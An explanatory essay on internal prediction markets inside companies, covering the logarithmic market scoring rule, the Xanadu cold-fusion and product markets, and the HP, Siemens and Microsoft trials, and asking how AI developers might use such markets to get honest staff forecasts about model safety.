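# Internal prediction markets at AI developers: what Xanadu's cold-fusion bets and later company markets show about honest staff forecasts

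## How bets inside a company become a probability

In an internal prediction market, only a company's staff can trade, and the contracts pay out according to a future event, such as whether a product ships by the end of June or whether sales reach a target. Managers read the market price as the traders' joint probability for the event. Hewlett-Packard, Google, Microsoft and Ford have all run such markets, and *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (Strumpf, 2009) put the number of companies that had tried them at more than a hundred. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), written for the lending company Upstart, found that early adopters usually dropped their markets after a trial, and advised against starting one except for a few limited uses.

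Companies that develop advanced AI have pressing questions of this kind, such as whether a new model will pass its safety tests or cause serious damage once people use it. The employees who build and test the models may have the best-informed answers. But they may also own shares in the company and depend on it for their careers, so they may not bet honestly.

### Why a company may not know what its staff know

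Employees have much of the information a company wants. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson, whose work supplies much of the theory of these markets, gives examples such as when projects will be complete, what next quarter's sales will be, and who would be good at which job. Hanson argues that a form or a simple question will not collect this information reliably, because employees know it has strategic value. They can misstate what they expect, and it is hard to catch them. A manager who does get an honest answer often prefers not to pass it on.

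A company's hierarchy adds to the problem. Executives have little time, so middle managers decide what information reaches them, and Strumpf points out that these managers may hold back whatever reflects badly on themselves. Their subordinates have little reason to contradict them and may suffer if they do. Adam Siegel, co-founder of the market software company Inkling, describes a case in the same journal issue. An IT manager at an energy company was installing Windows Vista for 10,000 people, and the project was late and over budget. Three vice-presidents were responsible for it, but their deputies were hiding the extent of the trouble from them. Going over the deputies' heads would have been "political suicide". Siegel sells the kind of software he recommends as a remedy, but the situation he describes is familiar.

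For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about a concern they thought important. About a third had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked or performed. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them in a bad light. All 40 were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the proportion among employees in general could be quite different. But the paper also reviews older research showing that people dislike delivering bad news, including several studies which found that subordinates play it down when they report to superiors.

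After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers disagreed with each other about the risk of main engine failure. Those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman got these figures largely by asking, which suggests that management could have had them too. A market would have given the managers a single number, but they could still have disbelieved it.

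Something similar may be happening at AI developers. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several employees of leading AI companies said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, but their accounts don't show what share of the staff agrees with them, or whether "unsafe" means a 5% or a 50% chance of a disaster. A market or a survey could provide a figure.

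### Contracts, prices and scores

The basic contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract on "the model ships by 30 June" might pay $1 if the model ships in time. If it trades at 54 cents, the market is putting the probability at 54%. The price reflects employees' beliefs because they trade for profit. An employee who thinks the chance is 70% expects to collect 70 cents on average from a contract that costs 54 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% sells, which pushes it down.

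The price only approximates a probability. Jason Collins's course chapter *Prediction markets* cites the economist Charles Manski's warning that the price also depends on how much money each trader has and how much risk each will accept. For example, a well-informed employee with no money in their account cannot move the price.

Every contract ends in a resolution, in which someone rules on whether the event happened, using criteria written in advance. The criteria for the shipping contract might require that paying customers can use the model by midnight on 30 June, so a demonstration to journalists would not count.

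Most companies use play money. The company might give each trader 10,000 points to start with, so nobody risks their own money and gambling law is less of a risk for the company. According to Collins's chapter, there is evidence that play-money markets can forecast as well as real-money ones if traders have a reason to care, such as recognition or a small prize. Henry Berg and Todd Proebsting, who ran markets at Microsoft, warn in the journal issue against rewarding only the top few traders. Someone in fortieth place gains nothing from a small, likely profit, so he does better to bet on a long shot, whatever he believes. A raffle in which each point buys a ticket avoids this problem, but traders resented it when people with small balances won. As a compromise, Berg and Proebsting sometimes offered a large raffle prize and a smaller prize for the top trader.

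Two measures show how good the prices were as forecasts. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the contracts that traded at 70% should have paid out. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A price of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

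Good calibration alone can be nearly useless. If a company has a serious incident in one month out of ten, a market that stays at 10% every month is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, but gives no warning of which months will be bad. A market that stood at 60% in the bad months and 5% in the others would have a better Brier score, about 0.02.

### The market maker

On a stock exchange, a buyer needs a seller. In a thin market, one with few traders or few trades, an employee who learns something may find nobody to trade with. A deeper problem is that when traders can win only from one another, each should suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows something they don't. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that, in theory, perfectly rational traders would then never trade.

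A market maker deals with both problems. It is a rule or program that always offers to buy and sell. A sponsor, here the company, covers its losses in exchange for information. The software company Xanadu ran an early market maker on paper around 1990. The usual one today is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

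Hanson began with a way of paying a single forecaster. She states a probability, and after the event she receives a score equal to a constant plus b times the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. The number b sets the size of the payments. Hanson then let any number of people share one score. There is always a current forecast, and anyone may replace it by agreeing to pay the previous forecaster's score and receive the score for the new forecast.

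Traders normally see this as buying and selling shares. Each Yes share pays 1 if the event happens and each No share pays 1 if it does not. If traders together hold *yes* shares of the first sort and *no* shares of the second, the market maker calculates

C = b · ln(e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b))

and charges for each trade the amount by which it raises C. The price of a Yes share is the derivative of C with respect to *yes*, the rate at which C rises as someone buys a tiny amount more:

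price of Yes = e^(yes/b) / (e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b))

The Yes and No prices always add up to 1. When traders hold equal numbers of both, each costs 0.50.

In a new market with b = 100 on whether a model will ship by 30 June, the price of Yes starts at 50%. An employee on the project believes the true chance is 20%, so she buys No shares. Each purchase raises the price of No and lowers the price of Yes. She needs 100 · ln 4, or about 139, shares to bring Yes down to 20%. Her trade raises C from 100 · ln 2, about 69, to 100 · ln 5, about 161, and she pays the difference, about 92. If the model is late, her shares pay 139 and she gains about 47. If it ships on time, she loses the 92. Because she thinks the model has an 80% chance of being late, she expects to gain 0.8 × 47 − 0.2 × 92, or about 19.

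She could have stopped earlier or gone further. The table shows what she should expect from each choice, given her belief of 20%.

| Yes price where she stops | No shares bought | Cost (lost if the model ships on time) | Gain if it is late | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41 | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| 30% | 85 | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| 20% | 139 | 92 | 47 | 19 |
| 10% | 220 | 161 | 59 | 15 |
| 5% | 294 | 230 | 64 | 5 |

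Her expected profit is greatest when she moves the price to exactly 20%, because she thinks a No share is worth 0.80 on average. While No costs less than 0.80, buying another share adds to her expected profit, and once it costs more, buying another reduces it. The same argument works for any belief and any starting price, so a trader who cares only about expected winnings does best to move the price to the probability she believes.

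The table also shows how a budget can limit her bet. With only 51 points in her account, she would have to stop at 30%, and a cautious trader might choose to stop there anyway.

Now suppose a colleague thinks the chance is 40% and moves the price back up from 20%. He will gain about 69 if the model ships on time or lose about 29 if it is late. Together, the two employees lose 22 in the first case and gain 18 in the second, the same as if one person had moved the price from 50% to 40%. Hanson shows that this always holds, so in either case the sponsor's cost depends only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade in between.

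The sponsor's loss therefore has a limit. On a yes/no question that opens at 50%, the company can lose at most b · ln 2, about 69 in this example, and only if traders push the price all the way to the right answer. A contract on a serious incident that opens at 5% could lose the company about 300 if traders foresee the incident and buy. If 5% is about right, that would rarely happen, and the average loss would be at most 20.

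Choosing b is difficult, and Chen and Pennock call it "more art than science". If b is too small, one modest bet can swing the price, and if it is too large, even a big bet hardly moves it. At Microsoft, Berg and Proebsting estimated how many people would trade and set b so that the price of an outcome would reach 99% if they all spent everything they had on it. Running a market maker seems worth the effort. Ken Kittlitz of Consensus Point, which sells prediction-market software, told Hanson that markets with a market maker had at least ten times as many trades as those without.

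The argument for honesty covers only someone who trades once. A person who can trade again may bluff, pushing the price the wrong way in the hope that others follow and then profiting from the correction. How tempting this is depends on what the traders know, according to theoretical work that Chen and Pennock review. If several testers examine the same model separately, so that their findings agree only because the model is the same, each does best to trade honestly at once. If each employee instead knows about a different, unrelated part of a project, honest trading at the first chance is no longer the best strategy for everyone. The argument also assumes that traders have nothing else at stake. An employee who could win 47 points might also annoy the head of her department, which the table doesn't count.

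### What an AI developer might ask

Yagudin and colleagues suggest that a good question should have a clear outcome and concern something that staff know about and managers are unsure how to handle. They add that even accurate prices are of little use if they don't change any decision. Several questions at an AI developer could meet these criteria.

A company could offer a contract on whether a serious incident will occur within a set period, such as the three months after a release. The contract would have to define "serious" carefully. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those companies. At that rate, a contract on any incident would trade near 100% and be useless to managers, but one on an incident that forces the company to withdraw a model might be informative. The company could also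 make the contract conditional on the release, returning everyone's stakes if the release never goes ahead.

Staff could also bet on whether the next model will fail a particular safety test. The people preparing the test may have a good idea of the result, which could arrive within weeks, so the company would soon learn whether its market was accurate. A question about missed release dates would be closer to what other companies have asked their staff. But a date can slip for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power, so a developer that cares about release readiness would do better to ask whether the model will meet the company's safety conditions by that date.

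The company could also ask whether a model will cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The company usually decides this itself, so an employee who is sure that the model has crossed the threshold, but expects managers to decide otherwise, would make money by betting on No.

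## Xanadu, 1989 to 1992: cold fusion and the company's own product

Xanadu, a small software firm in California, was one of the first companies to run an internal prediction market. Its staff bet first on the cold fusion controversy and then on whether they would finish their own product. Hanson, who set up both markets, describes them in *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, drawing on old emails kept by Roger Gregory, who worked on the Xanadu project. At least one other person who worked there added memories in the comments.

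### The company and its owner

Xanadu was developing a system for publishing and linking documents, which Hanson compares to a different kind of World Wide Web. Ted Nelson had started the project decades earlier, and the product was very late. In *The Curse of Xanadu*, Wolf (1995) called it "the longest-running vaporware project in the history of computing", meaning software that is announced but never released. Nelson called the article "libelous" in a 1996 interview quoted by Grand Text Auto (2004), and complained that it made the team look like "blundering hobbyists".

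When the markets opened, Xanadu belonged to Autodesk, whose program AutoCAD dominated computer-aided design on personal computers. Autodesk's founder, John Walker, had helped fund Nelson's work, according to the Computer History Museum's *AutoCAD AutoDesk software*. Hoffer (1989), in *Xanadu*, a message posted online that October, put Xanadu's office in Palo Alto and Autodesk in Sausalito, on the far side of San Francisco.

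Hanson had moved to Silicon Valley in 1984 to do AI research and worked with Xanadu on the side. People at Xanadu hoped to improve public debate by making it easy to find criticism of whatever one was reading. In Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson recalls that he began to doubt this approach around 1988 and wondered what else might work. He became interested in betting markets, and in January 1989 he ran a simple one on who would win a poker party, according to Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline*.

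### Cold fusion on the common-room wall

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion powers the sun and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees, so producing it in a jar might have provided cheap energy. Other scientists rushed to repeat the experiment and argued about whether the effect was real, and some offered to bet on it.

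In April Hanson opened a market on cold fusion for Xanadu's employees and consultants. They could bet on whether, by 1 January 1991, a device smaller than one litre would have used room-temperature fusion to generate over 1 watt more power than it consumed. The power consumed had to include a share of the energy used to make or separate the device's components. Otherwise, someone might have claimed success while ignoring, for example, the energy needed to extract heavy water.

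The market maker was a paper device on a wall of the main common room. It lost money on average, as a subsidised market maker should. Eighteen people took part, and anyone who entered the room could see how much each had staked. The price fell slowly and had reached 7% by May 1990. Hanson replaced the market with a new one that month, more than seven months before the contract's deadline. No device met the contract's conditions by the deadline.

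Hanson told Midas Oracle that he started the cold-fusion market in April 1989 and its successor in May 1990. The title of his post suggests 1990 for the cold-fusion market, and his George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, also gives 1990 as the year of the Xanadu markets.

A price of 7% was sensible, but it took little forecasting skill by May 1990, when most physicists had already given up on cold fusion and anyone at Xanadu could read about the failed experiments. The market showed that a paper market maker could keep a small group of colleagues trading for a year, and that the price could move in the right direction as evidence came in.

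### The made-up prices in Hanson's 1990 paper

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) also discusses a cold-fusion market and graphs its prices. These prices are hypothetical, not from the market at Xanadu. They come from an article in *Science* in which Robert Pool imagined how such a market might have behaved in the spring of 1989. Hanson says his ideas came from discussions with friends, most of them connected with Xanadu, but he never mentions that people there had been betting on cold fusion.

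The paper is about academic research, where Hanson argues that scientists do well by pleasing the colleagues who review their work, even if they turn out to be wrong. He proposes letting anyone bet on disputed scientific questions, so that people who are right early gain money and reputation, and newspapers can report the price as the current consensus. Sponsors could subsidise automatic market makers for questions they care about.

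Hanson answers more than thirty objections, and some of his answers work much better for science than for a company. On insider trading, he writes that "nature has no insiders or employees". He also thinks traders will rarely be able to tamper with the result, since nobody can change a basic fact about nature to win a bet. Cold fusion was therefore close to an ideal subject, but a company's own product is much harder because the best-informed traders are also the people building it.

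He does tell a story about a company with something to hide, a food manufacturer that wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. The company could spend heavily to push the price down. But employees who knew it was bluffing might bet against it anonymously and collect "a little free money". Word could then get out, and outside investors would join in. These employees can bet against their employer because they are anonymous, whereas at Xanadu everyone's stakes were posted on the wall.

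### Betting on the product

In May 1990, a market opened on the claim "Xanadu will deliver its product before Premier Deng of China dies." Deng Xiaoping, then 85, was China's most powerful politician, although he was never premier. People at Xanadu hoped their product could help China through a transition to democracy after his death.

The idea came from Marc Stiegler, the manager at Xanadu, whose support Hanson calls crucial. Stiegler already knew that the product might not be ready soon, and he wanted the market price to remind employees of that risk. In Hanson's theory, by contrast, a sponsor pays for information that it lacks. Hanson doesn't describe any decision that Stiegler made because of the price.

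The price started at around 70%. Because the deadline was Deng's death, this number combined a forecast about the software with one about his health. Suppose a trader was certain that Xanadu would deliver in exactly two years and gave Deng a 15% chance of dying in any given year. The chance that Deng would still be alive at delivery was 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, so the trader should have valued the contract at only 72%. Someone who feared a longer delay, or thought the project might fail altogether, should have valued it well below that. A price of 70% therefore reflected more optimism about the product than it seems to. A fixed date would have made the price easier to interpret.

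On 20 August 1992 Autodesk announced that it was giving up its share in Xanadu and would stop supporting the work, to concentrate on computer-aided design. Fourmilab's *Farewell, Xanadu* reproduces the press release. The market ended when Autodesk withdrew its support. Deng died in February 1997, nearly seven years after the market opened, and Xanadu had still not delivered by then.

The word "deliver" could have caused a dispute. A former employee recalls in the comments on Overcoming Bias that a handful of customers were testing the software in the company's last year. A trader holding Yes contracts might have argued that this counted as delivery. Hanson evidently thinks it did not, and most people would probably agree, but the contract did not settle the point. The cold-fusion contract was much more exact, even though the answer mattered much less to the company.

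### Why the price may have been too high

The two markets had very different squared errors, the measure that the Brier score averages over many questions. The cold-fusion market's price of 7% for something that didn't happen gives a squared error of 0.07², or about 0.005. The product market's price of 70%, also for something that didn't happen, gives 0.49, nearly twice the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50%. The cold-fusion question threatened nobody's job, while the product question asked traders to judge their own work or that of their colleagues. The difference could suggest, but doesn't prove, that staff bet honestly on outside events and dishonestly, or at least blindly, on their own company.

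However, the comparison is unfair to the second market, because the 7% was the last price in a market that had run for a year as news about cold fusion kept getting worse, while the 70% was an opening price. It is unclear whether traders had arrived at the 70% themselves or the market maker had started there. Comparing the two opening prices or the two final prices would be fairer, but Hanson gives neither pair.

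Two outcomes are also very little evidence of whether the prices were accurate. Suppose the true chance for the contract priced at 70% was either 70% or 35%. The probability of failure was 30% in the first case and 65% in the second, so the failure should only about double the odds that the price was inflated. The failure of cold fusion is even less informative, because it had a probability of 93% if the true chance of success was 7%, and 99% if the true chance was 1%.

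The recollections of people who were there are better evidence that the price was too high. One of them, probably Hanson, wrote on Overcoming Bias that project insiders "acted very confident of success", as usual, while people on the periphery had more doubts. The price settled between the two views, and the commenter thought it would have been lower if more outsiders had been able to trade. It did fall, "but not that far, at least for a while". This sounds like the optimism bias that researchers later measured across many contracts at larger companies. But the insiders may not have been as confident as they acted, and these recollections date from many years later, when everyone knew how the project had ended.

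The former employee offered another explanation. The active traders were all software developers, who could follow the progress of the software but couldn't see much of what was happening at Autodesk. The former employee concluded that a market needs people with several points of view. The traders might therefore have judged the programming quite well but missed the chance that Autodesk, their owner, would lose interest. This cannot be the whole story, since Autodesk supported the project for more than two years after the market opened and the product still wasn't finished. The delay may well have been one reason Autodesk gave up.

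Traders may also have kept their doubts to themselves. Another commenter suggested that employees who predicted failure might seem disloyal, and asked how Xanadu had dealt with this. The reply, apparently from Hanson, was that the market "was not anonymous, which may indeed have been a mistake". Stiegler wanted people to think about failure, which should have made betting on it easier. But the programmers could also see the stakes, and they might have been less pleased. Hanson pointed out in a 1990 paper that a single rational person can stop a bubble in a thin market by betting against it, but at Xanadu that person's name would have been on the common-room wall.

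The staff also had a financial reason to bet the other way. They might lose their jobs if the project failed, so a bet on failure would have worked as insurance. Hanson similarly argues that companies founded to exploit cold fusion could have protected themselves by betting that it wasn't real. If Xanadu's developers had insured themselves this way, the price would have been too low. They may not have thought of it, or the stakes may have been too small to make up for a lost salary.

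Optimism, ignorance of the parent company and fear of seeming disloyal would all have raised the price, so the price cannot show which of them did. A second market in the same contract, with secret bets, could have shown whether fear mattered. A contract on whether Xanadu would deliver its product if Autodesk kept paying would have removed most of the uncertainty about the parent company. Xanadu tried neither, and with so few traders the results might have been hard to interpret anyway.

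An AI developer would want to know which explanation was right, because the remedies are different. If staff are afraid, hiding their names may help. But anonymous bets wouldn't correct the forecasts of a team that sincerely believes its model is ready, or of engineers who don't know that executives are about to change the release plan. For those problems, the developer would need traders from outside the team.

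### Whether Xanadu was first

Hanson wrote in his post that he helped create a market at Xanadu in 1990, and that he knew of no earlier one that existed mainly because people other than the traders wanted the information in its prices. That date and purpose fit the product market, which Stiegler wanted for the company's sake, better than the cold-fusion market. Hanson asked readers for earlier examples. Midas Oracle instead counts from the cold-fusion market of April 1989 and credits him with the first corporate prediction market "until evidence of the contrary". The timeline also lists a market that economists at the University of Iowa opened in 1988, but it was for members of the university and had fewer than 200 traders and less than $5,000.

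The investor Jeffrey Wernick made a rival claim much later. In Overcoming Bias' *Hail Jeffrey Wernick*, Hanson reports that Wernick told him he had founded and managed two firms that used prediction markets, beginning in 1981. The first was AVI Portfolio Services, which sold a financial risk model and grew from 8 employees to 20. According to Wernick, the firm used bets to decide almost everything. When it considered hiring someone, traders could buy an asset that paid nothing if the person left within six months and otherwise paid more the higher outside evaluators rated their work. The firm ran similar markets on every existing employee. It also considered 20 to 30 new features for its model, ran markets on how profitable each would be if built, and built five.

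Employees and many clients could trade by calling or faxing a secretary, who kept the records, and they could stay anonymous if they wished. At the peak, 15 to 20 markets were open at once. Most had between $75,000 and $250,000 at stake, and a few reached several million. Wernick said nobody had reported worries about people betting against a colleague or a feature and then sabotaging them. But he also said he discouraged staff from talking to him about anything except complaints about him or advice from him, so he might not have heard.

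Wernick sold AVI in 1984 and started a property business, where, he said, 60 to 80 employees and tenants traded for another 10 to 15 years. As a venture capitalist, he then offered to take a smaller share of companies whose founders would adopt his methods of governance. Some founders accepted other conditions, but none accepted prediction markets, because they trusted their own judgement more.

If all this is true, Wernick's markets came years before Xanadu's and were far more ambitious. Hanson accepted the story and wrote that his dream had been "tried successfully years before I even thought of it". But a commenter on Overcoming Bias who claimed to have worked with Wernick remembered him as a top-down manager who told "a lot of fantastic stories". The commenter doubted that anyone could have run such a system on paper and urged Hanson to ask for details of the procedures.

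Wernick's published biographies don't settle the matter. LittleSis' *Jeffrey Wernick* confirms that he founded AVI and sold it in 1984, but describes its business without mentioning any internal markets. CfC St. Moritz's *Jeffrey Wernick* doesn't mention them either, and gives his age at the sale as 24. He would have been about 28, since he was 15 in 1971 according to LittleSis. The error is small, but it is a reason to want documents.

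Hanson has an interest in the Xanadu story too, since he ran those markets. But he had emails from the time, and a former employee who joined the discussion remembered the product market. Xanadu's therefore seems to be the earliest internal prediction market with reasonably good evidence, though Wernick's firms may have had earlier ones. Trading records from AVI could help establish who was first. They could also show whether people bet honestly on their colleagues when they had real money at stake and could stay anonymous.

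## Sales and deadline markets at Hewlett-Packard, Siemens and Microsoft

Hanson's account of Xanadu includes no other forecast to compare with the market's price, so it is hard to tell whether the market improved on what managers already believed. In the late 1990s, Hewlett-Packard (HP) ran markets on product sales, which it was already forecasting in other ways. Siemens ran a market on a software deadline at about the same time, and Microsoft began using markets to forecast deadlines in 2004.

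### Hewlett-Packard's sales forecasts

HP's research laboratories and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) began a joint project in 1996 to see whether a market could collect what employees knew. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes the twelve markets the project ran up to May 1999. The first was on the size of the staff's profit-sharing bonus. The other eleven were on a product's sales in a given month, usually three months ahead, because managers had little use for shorter-range forecasts.

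Each market divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges. Each range had its own contract, which paid $1 if the result fell within that range. To get a single forecast, Chen and Plott treated the prices as probabilities and calculated the average result. For example, if contracts on sales of 0–100, 100–200 and 200–300 units traded at 20, 50 and 30 cents, the forecast, using the midpoint of each range, would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 250, or 160 units.

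The markets had no market maker, so employees could trade only with each other. In all twelve markets, the contract prices added up to more than $1, and Chen and Plott had to scale them down. In theory, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit by selling one of each contract, but prices moved too much for anyone to complete all the trades. Hanson's market maker would have prevented this problem.

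Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market. Most worked in marketing or finance, and Chen and Plott chose them because they knew different things, such as the plans of big customers or HP's pricing strategy. About five more came from the research laboratories, knew little or nothing about the product, and were there to give the others someone to trade with. Each market lasted a week but was open only from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. and from 4.30 p.m. to 8 a.m., because managers didn't want trading to distract people from their work.

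HP gave each trader some cash and contracts to start with, so nobody risked their own money. Chen told King (2006), in *Workers, Place Your Bets*, that the budget allowed an average of only $50 per person per event. Traders used ID numbers instead of names, but anyone could see the numbers and follow what a particular trader did during the week.

HP had an official forecast for eight of the twelve events. The table compares these forecasts with the market's, which are based on the last half of the trades.

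| Market held | Product | Official forecast | Market forecast | Actual sales | Official error | Market error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | A | 249 | 230 | 220 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| January 1997 | B | 1,838 | 1,794 | 1,152 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| May 1997 | C | 1,681 | 1,690 | 1,840 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| May 1997 | D | 1,501 | 1,512 | 2,210 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| May 1997 | B | 90 | 97 | 128 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
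| June 1997 | C | 2,084 | 1,861 | 2,002 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| June 1997 | D | 1,786 | 1,746 | 1,788 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| June 1997 | E | 119 | 125 | 166 | 28.3% | 24.9% |

The market was closer in six cases out of eight, which would happen about 14% of the time if each method were equally likely to win. Its average error was 19.8%, against 22.0% for the official forecast, and about half of that gain came from product A alone. Chen and Plott calculated the probability of a gap in average error this large arising by chance as 7% to 8% when they ignored the highest range of sales, which had no upper limit, and 2% to 3% when they counted it at its lower limit. Six of the eight comparisons come from two batches of three, so the same traders may have repeated the same mistakes. Chen and Plott's conclusion that the markets "consistently beat" the official forecasts is too strong.

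The market did better at predicting whether sales would be above or below the official forecast. Chen and Plott checked which side of the forecast had more than half of the market's probability, and actual sales fell on that side all eight times. The chance of this from random guessing is 1 in 256. A manager could therefore have used the market to decide which way to adjust the official forecast, though in one of the eight cases, product D in June, sales beat the forecast by only two units.

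It is less clear whether the traders were honest. HP also used the official forecast to set sales quotas and pay, so a sales team might prefer a low forecast that is easy to beat. The official forecast was too low in five cases, and in four of them the market's was slightly higher. The traders may have corrected for some deliberate caution, but not much. In May 1997 the official forecast for product D was about 700 units too low, and the market's was only 11 units higher. The traders may have known no more than the official forecasters, or they may have held back what they knew because they also wanted a low forecast.

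The official forecast was also an imperfect benchmark. Chen and Plott had heard that the forecasters used the market's activity as an input more than once, which would have hidden some of the market's advantage. Staff who worked towards their quotas may also have made the official forecast come true.

HP did not keep using the markets. Chen told King that the improvement in accuracy "was not high enough to be adopted", and Yagudin and colleagues believe that the markets stopped when the collaboration with Caltech ended.

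### A correction for very small groups

HP's last three markets had only 12, 12 and 7 active traders. Their forecasts were off by 49%, 53% and 10%, and there were no official forecasts to compare them with. Chen then worked with two HP colleagues, Leslie Fine and Bernardo Huberman, on a method for groups of fewer than 15 people.

The first version, which Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001) present in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, has two stages. People first trade in a market, mainly so that the organisers can measure how much risk each of them likes to take. They then privately state probabilities for a different event, and the organisers pay them by the same kind of logarithmic score that Hanson's market maker uses. A formula combines their answers:

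P(outcome) is proportional to p₁^β₁ × p₂^β₂ × … × pₙ^βₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first person gave to the outcome, and β₁ corrects for that person's attitude to risk.

Suppose a company asks three engineers whether a launch will slip. Without any evidence, each would say 50%. Each has seen a different problem and now puts the chance at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three sets of odds gives 343 to 27, or about 93%. This is higher than the average of their estimates, 70%, because the engineers have three separate reasons to expect a delay.

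A cautious engineer who believes a launch has a 70% chance of being late might say 60%, to avoid a large loss if it is on time. An exponent of about 2.1 would turn her 60% back into 70%. The method estimates each person's exponent from the value and riskiness of their holdings in the first-stage market, and from whether that market's prices added up to more or less than the payout.

If the engineers all expect a delay because they read the same status report, multiplying their odds counts that report more than once, and the answer should stay at 70%. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2002) corrects for this by adding a game called "What Do We All Know". Players make their own forecast and also state what they think everyone knows. Their payment in the game depends on how closely they match another player, and on how much probability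 that player gave to the actual outcome. The formula divides each person's forecast by the shared one, multiplies the results, and counts the shared forecast once. If the status report alone justified 60%, and private evidence raised each of three engineers' forecasts to 70%, the combined answer would be 85%.

HP tested both versions on Stanford students in its laboratory. In the 2001 experiments, groups of 8 to 13 students tried to identify which of ten letters the experimenters had secretly picked. Each student drew a few balls from an urn that held three balls for the right letter and one for each of the others. The experimenters could calculate exactly what someone who had seen every draw should believe, and they scored each method by its distance from that ideal, with zero being perfect. The market averaged 1.18, the best individual 1.02 and the new method 0.40. A forecast that ignored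 the draws scored 1.69.

Most of the improvement came from multiplying the students' forecasts together, which scored 0.51 even without the correction for risk. The correction improved the results in three sessions but made them slightly or clearly worse in the other two. In the 2002 experiments, where some of the draws were shared, Chen and colleagues found that the version with the extra game beat both the market and the best individual.

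These are the best-controlled results from HP, but the students had no boss to please and no project to protect. The draws were also independent by design, and it was obvious which ones everyone had seen. By contrast, engineers who have worked together for a year may not remember whether they noticed a problem themselves or heard about it from a colleague.

McCullagh (2006), in *Tech lessons learned from the wisdom of crowds*, describes HP's trials of BRAIN, software that gave each employee a profile based on their attitude to risk, on real business questions. Its forecasts of computer memory prices had an error of 2.5%, compared with 4% for HP's existing method, and a trial on the operating profits of HP's services business went similarly well. McCullagh doesn't say how many forecasts these figures are based on. Memory prices are also set largely outside the company, so employees had less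 reason to hide what they thought.

### Siemens and the deadline that planners thought possible

In Gerhard Ortner's experiment at Siemens, employees traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline, which was closer to the problem Xanadu's staff had faced. Yagudin and colleagues quote a summary by the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who wrote that the market predicted Siemens would definitely miss the deadline, while traditional planning tools suggested it could still be met. Yagudin and colleagues note that the market was the better predictor.

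Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe the Siemens and HP markets together. Both used real money and had between 20 and 60 traders, and the companies either gave traders something to trade with or matched their deposits. HP gave its traders something to trade with, so Siemens presumably matched deposits. If so, Siemens employees risked some of their own money and had a better reason than HP's traders to think carefully.

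The comparison with official planning makes this stronger evidence than a correct market forecast alone. But it was one project, and someone who expects every software project to be late would often be right too. The value of the warning also depends on how early it came, which the summary omits.

### Microsoft's ship date

Microsoft researcher Todd Proebsting started trial markets at the company in February 2004. He told Time that year, for its article *The End Of Management?*, that the markets had "worked great, but we had little to compare it to."

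*Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) reports that in August a manager from Microsoft's testing organisation, who had heard Proebsting give a talk, asked him when a team would finish a piece of software for the company's own programmers. The official date was November. Proebsting offered six contracts: before November, November, December, January, February, and later than February. He gave each trader $50. McCullagh counts 25 traders, all from the development team, while Cherry also mentions developers and managers from related teams and programmers who would use the product.

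Each contract opened at 16⅔ cents, or one chance in six. According to McCullagh's report of a talk by Proebsting, the price of "November" fell to 2.3 cents, or about 1 chance in 43, within two or three minutes. The woman responsible for the schedule tried to persuade her colleagues that they were wrong, but only got the price up to about 3 cents. The next day the director came to Proebsting's office and asked, "What have you done?" When people looked into it, they found that nobody had been telling management the product was behind schedule, and the product shipped in February.

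A price that falls this fast reflects what people knew before trading began. One or two traders could have caused the fall, since Proebsting's system used Hanson's market maker. But anyone who thought the team had even a 25% chance of meeting the date could then have paid 2.3 cents for a contract worth 25 cents to them. Apparently very few did, even though the scheduler encouraged them to.

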